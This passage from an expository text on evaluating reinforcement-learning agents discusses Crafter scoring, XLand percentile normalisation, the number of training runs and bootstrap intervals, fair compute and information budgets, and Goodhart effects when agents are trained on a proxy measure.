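The choice of score can reverse a ranking. According to Hafner's figures, a random agent unlocked each of the 22 achievements in 10.3 percent of episodes on average, and the curiosity method RND in 8.6 percent. But RND had the higher Crafter score, 2.0 to 1.6. The random agent's average was higher because of one achievement, waking up after sleep, which it unlocked in 94 percent of episodes and RND in 8 percent. RND drank water and built tables and wooden tools far more often.

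The formula needs success rates in percent. With fractions between 0 and 1, agent A would score 41 percent instead of 9. Hafner computes the score for each trained agent before averaging over agents. If one training run masters only the first of two tasks and another masters only the second, each scores 9.05. Averaging their success rates first would give 50 percent on both tasks and a score of 50, although neither agent can do both.

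### Comparing tasks that have different scales

Success rates share a scale, but in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) had to compare agents on tasks whose rewards did not. Their world, XLand, is a collection of simulated 3D landscapes where two or three players pursue goals such as holding a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. A player earns a point for every time step in which its goal is satisfied, up to 900. A player that starts next to the sphere can earn nearly 900 points, but one that has to search for it can't, because it earns nothing while searching.

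Averaging raw points gives the most weight to tasks where many points are available. Suppose the best known result is 800 points on one task and 10 on another. An agent that earns 800 and 0 averages 400, and an agent that earns 600 and 10 averages 305. Dividing each result by the best known result for that task reverses the order, since the first agent then averages 0.5 and the second 0.875.

Stooke and colleagues normalised scores in this way. They didn't know the best possible result for any game, so they used the best result from a mixture of already trained agents. They then sorted each agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest and recorded the percentiles from 0 to 50. The 10th percentile, for example, is the score that the agent matches or exceeds on 90 percent of games. They left out the upper half so that an agent couldn't offset widespread failure by excelling at a few games.

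One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every recorded percentile and better at one or more. Some pairs of agents therefore can't be ranked. This is reasonable when one agent fails less often and the other does better on typical tasks, because the choice between them depends on what someone needs.

Stooke and colleagues also measured participation, the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward at all. They trained five generations of agents, each of which learned partly by imitating the best agent of the one before. The results on held-out tasks were:

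| | Best agent after two generations | Best agent after five |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised scores | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100 percent because the reference is a set of earlier agents and not the true optimum.

Stooke and colleagues found that a few percent of the test tasks, on which no agent ever scored, were impossible, mostly because they required making another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The final agent's participation on the remaining tasks was 100 percent. A few impossible tasks lower only the bottom of a percentile curve, whereas judging agents by their worst result would give every one of them a zero. But it is risky to decide which tasks are impossible after seeing where one's own agent failed. People who haven't seen the results could try the tasks first.

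In XLand, a program set the goals, not the agents. It generated tasks and kept those on which the agent usually beat random actions but rarely scored high. The percentiles would work equally well for an agent that sets its own goals, provided it also accepts goals from outside. Pappalardo used percentiles to show how many tasks ULEE never solved.

### How many training runs are enough?

Two agents trained by the same method can end up very different, because training starts from random network weights and involves random choices. Self-directed agents may vary even more, since an early lucky discovery can change what they practise next. Testing one trained agent on thousands of tasks measures that agent precisely, but doesn't show what the method would produce if training were repeated.

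In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew a few runs at random to simulate individual studies. Most published studies on this benchmark had used three or five runs. The median score over games varied so much between samples that detecting a true improvement of 25 percent took about 25 runs, and detecting one of 10 percent took about 100.

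"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean instead of the ordinary mean or the median. It is the average of the middle half of the normalised scores, pooled from all tasks and runs. A few extreme results can't dominate it the way they can dominate an ordinary mean, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

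For an autotelic agent, though, the discarded quarters may contain the most interesting results. If an agent masters 15 of 20 goals in every run and always fails at the other five, its interquartile mean is already 100 percent, and learning the last five would not change it. The Crafter score would rise sharply, because it gives those five goals the most weight. An evaluator who reports an interquartile mean should therefore also report the share of goals the agent never reaches.

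Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting an interval with every score, calculated with the stratified bootstrap. For each task, the evaluator randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator computes the overall score from these runs and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. This method worked well with ten runs per task, but with three it produced intervals that were too narrow.

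LMA3, the agent in a text-based kitchen, learned its hardest recipe in only two of five runs. Bootstrapping those five results gives an interval from 0 to 80 percent for the share of runs that would learn the recipe, so that share remains very uncertain. Bootstrapping is useless when all five runs fail, because every resample contains only failures and the interval is 0 to 0. A method that teaches an agent a skill in 45 percent of runs would still fail five times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

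*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends bootstrap intervals as the default, but notes that they usually need more data to be narrow. If the results follow a suitable distribution, a standard confidence interval for a mean can require fewer runs.

More runs don't make two studies comparable if they define the final score differently. The algorithm CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, partly because CURL's developers reported a maximum score while others averaged the results at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result. The gap between maximum and end-of-training scores could be especially large for autotelic agents, which may forget a skill after moving on to other goals.

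### What both agents must have in common

A fair comparison of two learning methods gives both the same number of steps in the environment. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) describes Crafter's standard budget of a million steps as one of the benchmark's main strengths, because it makes results from different papers comparable. However, in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) trained their agent EMERALD for 10 million steps. It scored 58.1 percent, against 50.5 percent for human experts. They also measured success after training, whereas Hafner counts every episode, including the early ones before the agent has learned anything. The best agent in Hafner's paper scored 10.0 percent, and the gap between that and EMERALD's score reflects the longer training and the different scoring as well as the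 better method.

The comparison with people also depends on the formula. The largest version of DreamerV3, an earlier algorithm that Burchi and Timofte trained for the same 10 million steps, unlocked achievements in 74 percent of episodes on average, while the experts averaged 63 percent. DreamerV3's Crafter score was only 39.6 percent because it never made an iron tool or collected a diamond. EMERALD made iron tools, which accounts for much of its lead over DreamerV3, but it collected a diamond in only 0.5 percent of episodes, compared with 12 percent for the experts.

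Equal steps don't mean equal computation. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SGRL, in which a language model writes a program that proposes goals to a learning agent. They compared it with two earlier methods that query a language model during training, ELLM and AdaRefiner, and with PPO, which uses no language model. All four trained for 5 million steps in Craftax-Classic, the fast version of Crafter. The last column below follows from their training speeds:

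| Method | Crafter score | Steps per second | Time for 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.8% | 13,530 | 6 minutes |
| ELLM | 28.4% | 90 | 15 hours |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5% | 30 | 46 hours |
| SGRL | 33.8% | 1,850 | 45 minutes |

SGRL learned the most from each step. But PPO could have taken about 37 million steps in the 45 minutes SGRL needed, and the experiment doesn't show what PPO would have scored by then. Someone training a physical robot should compare methods at equal steps, because each step takes time and wears out parts. In a fast simulator, equal computing time is usually the better basis.

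SGRL also started with more knowledge than PPO. Its language model had been pretrained on a lot of text about games, and its prompt included a description of Crafter and an instruction to write a function based on the order in which tools become available. PPO had to discover that order. An evaluator could estimate how much the prior knowledge contributed by renaming every object and tool with a meaningless word. If SGRL's lead disappeared, it probably came from the pretraining text.

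Agents may also differ in what they can observe. Under Hafner's rules, an agent can't read the map, its position or its inventory from the game's internal state, so it has to work them out from the image. SGRL's planner receives a text that lists nearby objects, the inventory and the player's health. A fair test would give any agent compared with SGRL the same information in a form it can use. In Pappalardo's study, the part of ULEE that generates goals had access to the complete state of the world during practice, while the policy saw only its immediate surroundings. The network that rewards DIAYN's skills also had access to the complete state, so the comparison between ULEE and DIAYN was fair in this respect.

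Differences in tuning are easier to overlook. Hafner tuned the Rainbow algorithm for Crafter but ran PPO with settings that others had tuned for Atari games. Rainbow scored 4.3 percent and PPO 4.6 percent, and the gap might well have been different with equal tuning.

When evaluators can't equalise what happens inside the agents, they can still compare behaviour. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people and five reasoning models explored small grid worlds without a reward, then took tests in altered versions of those worlds. The tests scored only what the participants did, so it didn't matter how a person or a model represented the world. People did better than the models in every environment, and the gap remained large for every prompt wording tried. The models' scores did change with the wording, so comparisons between language models should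 keep the prompt the same or report results for several prompts.

### What happens when agents train on the measure

A proxy can be a good guide to competence until someone trains agents to raise it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Matusch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the entropy of an agent's experience and its reward. If the relationship is linear, an agent whose entropy is two standard deviations above average should have a reward about 1.1 standard deviations above average. But this prediction applies only to agents like those in the sample, and training for entropy can produce a different kind of agent, such as one that stares at random pictures.

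In XLand, Stooke and colleagues selected their first two generations of agents for participation, which counts any player that satisfies its goal for at least one time step out of 900. They also rewarded these agents for reaching a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged exploration. Participation rose to 91 percent, but the 10th percentile was still only 23 percent. Participation had helped get agents to explore, but by then it no longer separated competent agents from barely successful ones. They trained the later generations on the ordinary reward and selected them by percentiles instead.

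An evaluator can detect this kind of failure by holding out a measure that isn't used to train the agent or to choose between its versions. If coverage keeps rising while success on held-out goals stays flat, coverage is no longer informative. Stooke and colleagues chose agents on one set of tasks and reported results on another, keeping similar worlds and games from appearing in both. This guards against agents that merely fit the selection tasks, but it can't reveal a skill that both sets leave out.

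Reporting several measures side by side also makes a misleading one easier to spot. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, argues that its measures can be interpreted only together. A system's abilities may keep changing simply because it is unstable, so rapid change counts as open-ended agency only if the system also keeps itself functioning. Similarly, a rising number of new goals is a good sign if the agent can still reach its old ones, but worrying otherwise.

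### The evaluation trap

In Goodhart's law, the target is fixed and the proxy drifts away from it. Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that the target can move too. Researchers build systems that do well on a benchmark, and over time they come to define the ability being measured as whatever the benchmark tests. They then have no way of noticing what the benchmark left out.

Kalaitzidis's main example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously. They criticise current AI systems for relying on human experts to manage their learning, and propose a design that decides for itself when to observe and when to act. To test it, they suggest counting the attempts it needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and the hours of speech it needs to learn a language as a child does. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could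 pass both tests even if engineers had chosen all its data and scheduled every stage of its training, because the tests measure how fast it learns and not whether it directs its own learning.

He therefore asks for externally controlled baselines, which are systems in which someone else chooses the data and decides when to switch between modes of learning. If the supposedly autonomous system behaves differently from these baselines, he counts that as evidence that its choices come from within. This is weak evidence, because an agent that chose its goals at random would also behave differently. A stronger test would be to record the goals one agent chose and give the same sequence to a second agent trained from a different random start. If the second agent learned just as well, the sequence was good, but fitting it to the learner's own progress had added nothing. A third agent with randomly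 chosen goals would show whether the sequence mattered at all.

Kalaitzidis also recommends interfering with a system while it learns, for instance by cutting off the feedback from its actions. If it carries on as before, it wasn't learning from that feedback. He criticises judging systems only by their output, but these tests also rely on observed behaviour, so in practice he disagrees with other evaluators mostly about which conditions to test. His paper offers an argument and a procedure but no experiment, and he acknowledges that the tests the procedure produces still need validation.

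Open worlds such as sandbox games suit these tests because an evaluator can change their rules and compare many kinds of agent in them. But Kalaitzidis warns that an open world can become a proxy if researchers settle on fixed tasks, a fixed scoring system and familiar training conditions. The open world Crafter shows some signs of this. It has a standard list of achievements and a standard score, which researchers have spent years developing agents to raise. *CrafterDojo* (2025) compares Crafter's role to that of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that computer-vision researchers use for quick checks before moving on to harder problems.

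How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent explored widely | Coverage under a stated definition of a state, compared with random actions over the same number of steps |
| The agent is broadly competent | Success on each held-out goal, including the share of goals it never reaches |
| One method is better than another | Equal steps or computing time, equal prior knowledge and information, and an interval for the difference, preferably from ten or more runs of each |
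| Practice helped | The same test for an unpractised copy of the agent |
| Choosing its own goals helped | The same learner and goal space with random goals, and with a sequence of goals that another agent chose |
| The agent outperforms people | Results for each task, with the practice time and information that each side had |
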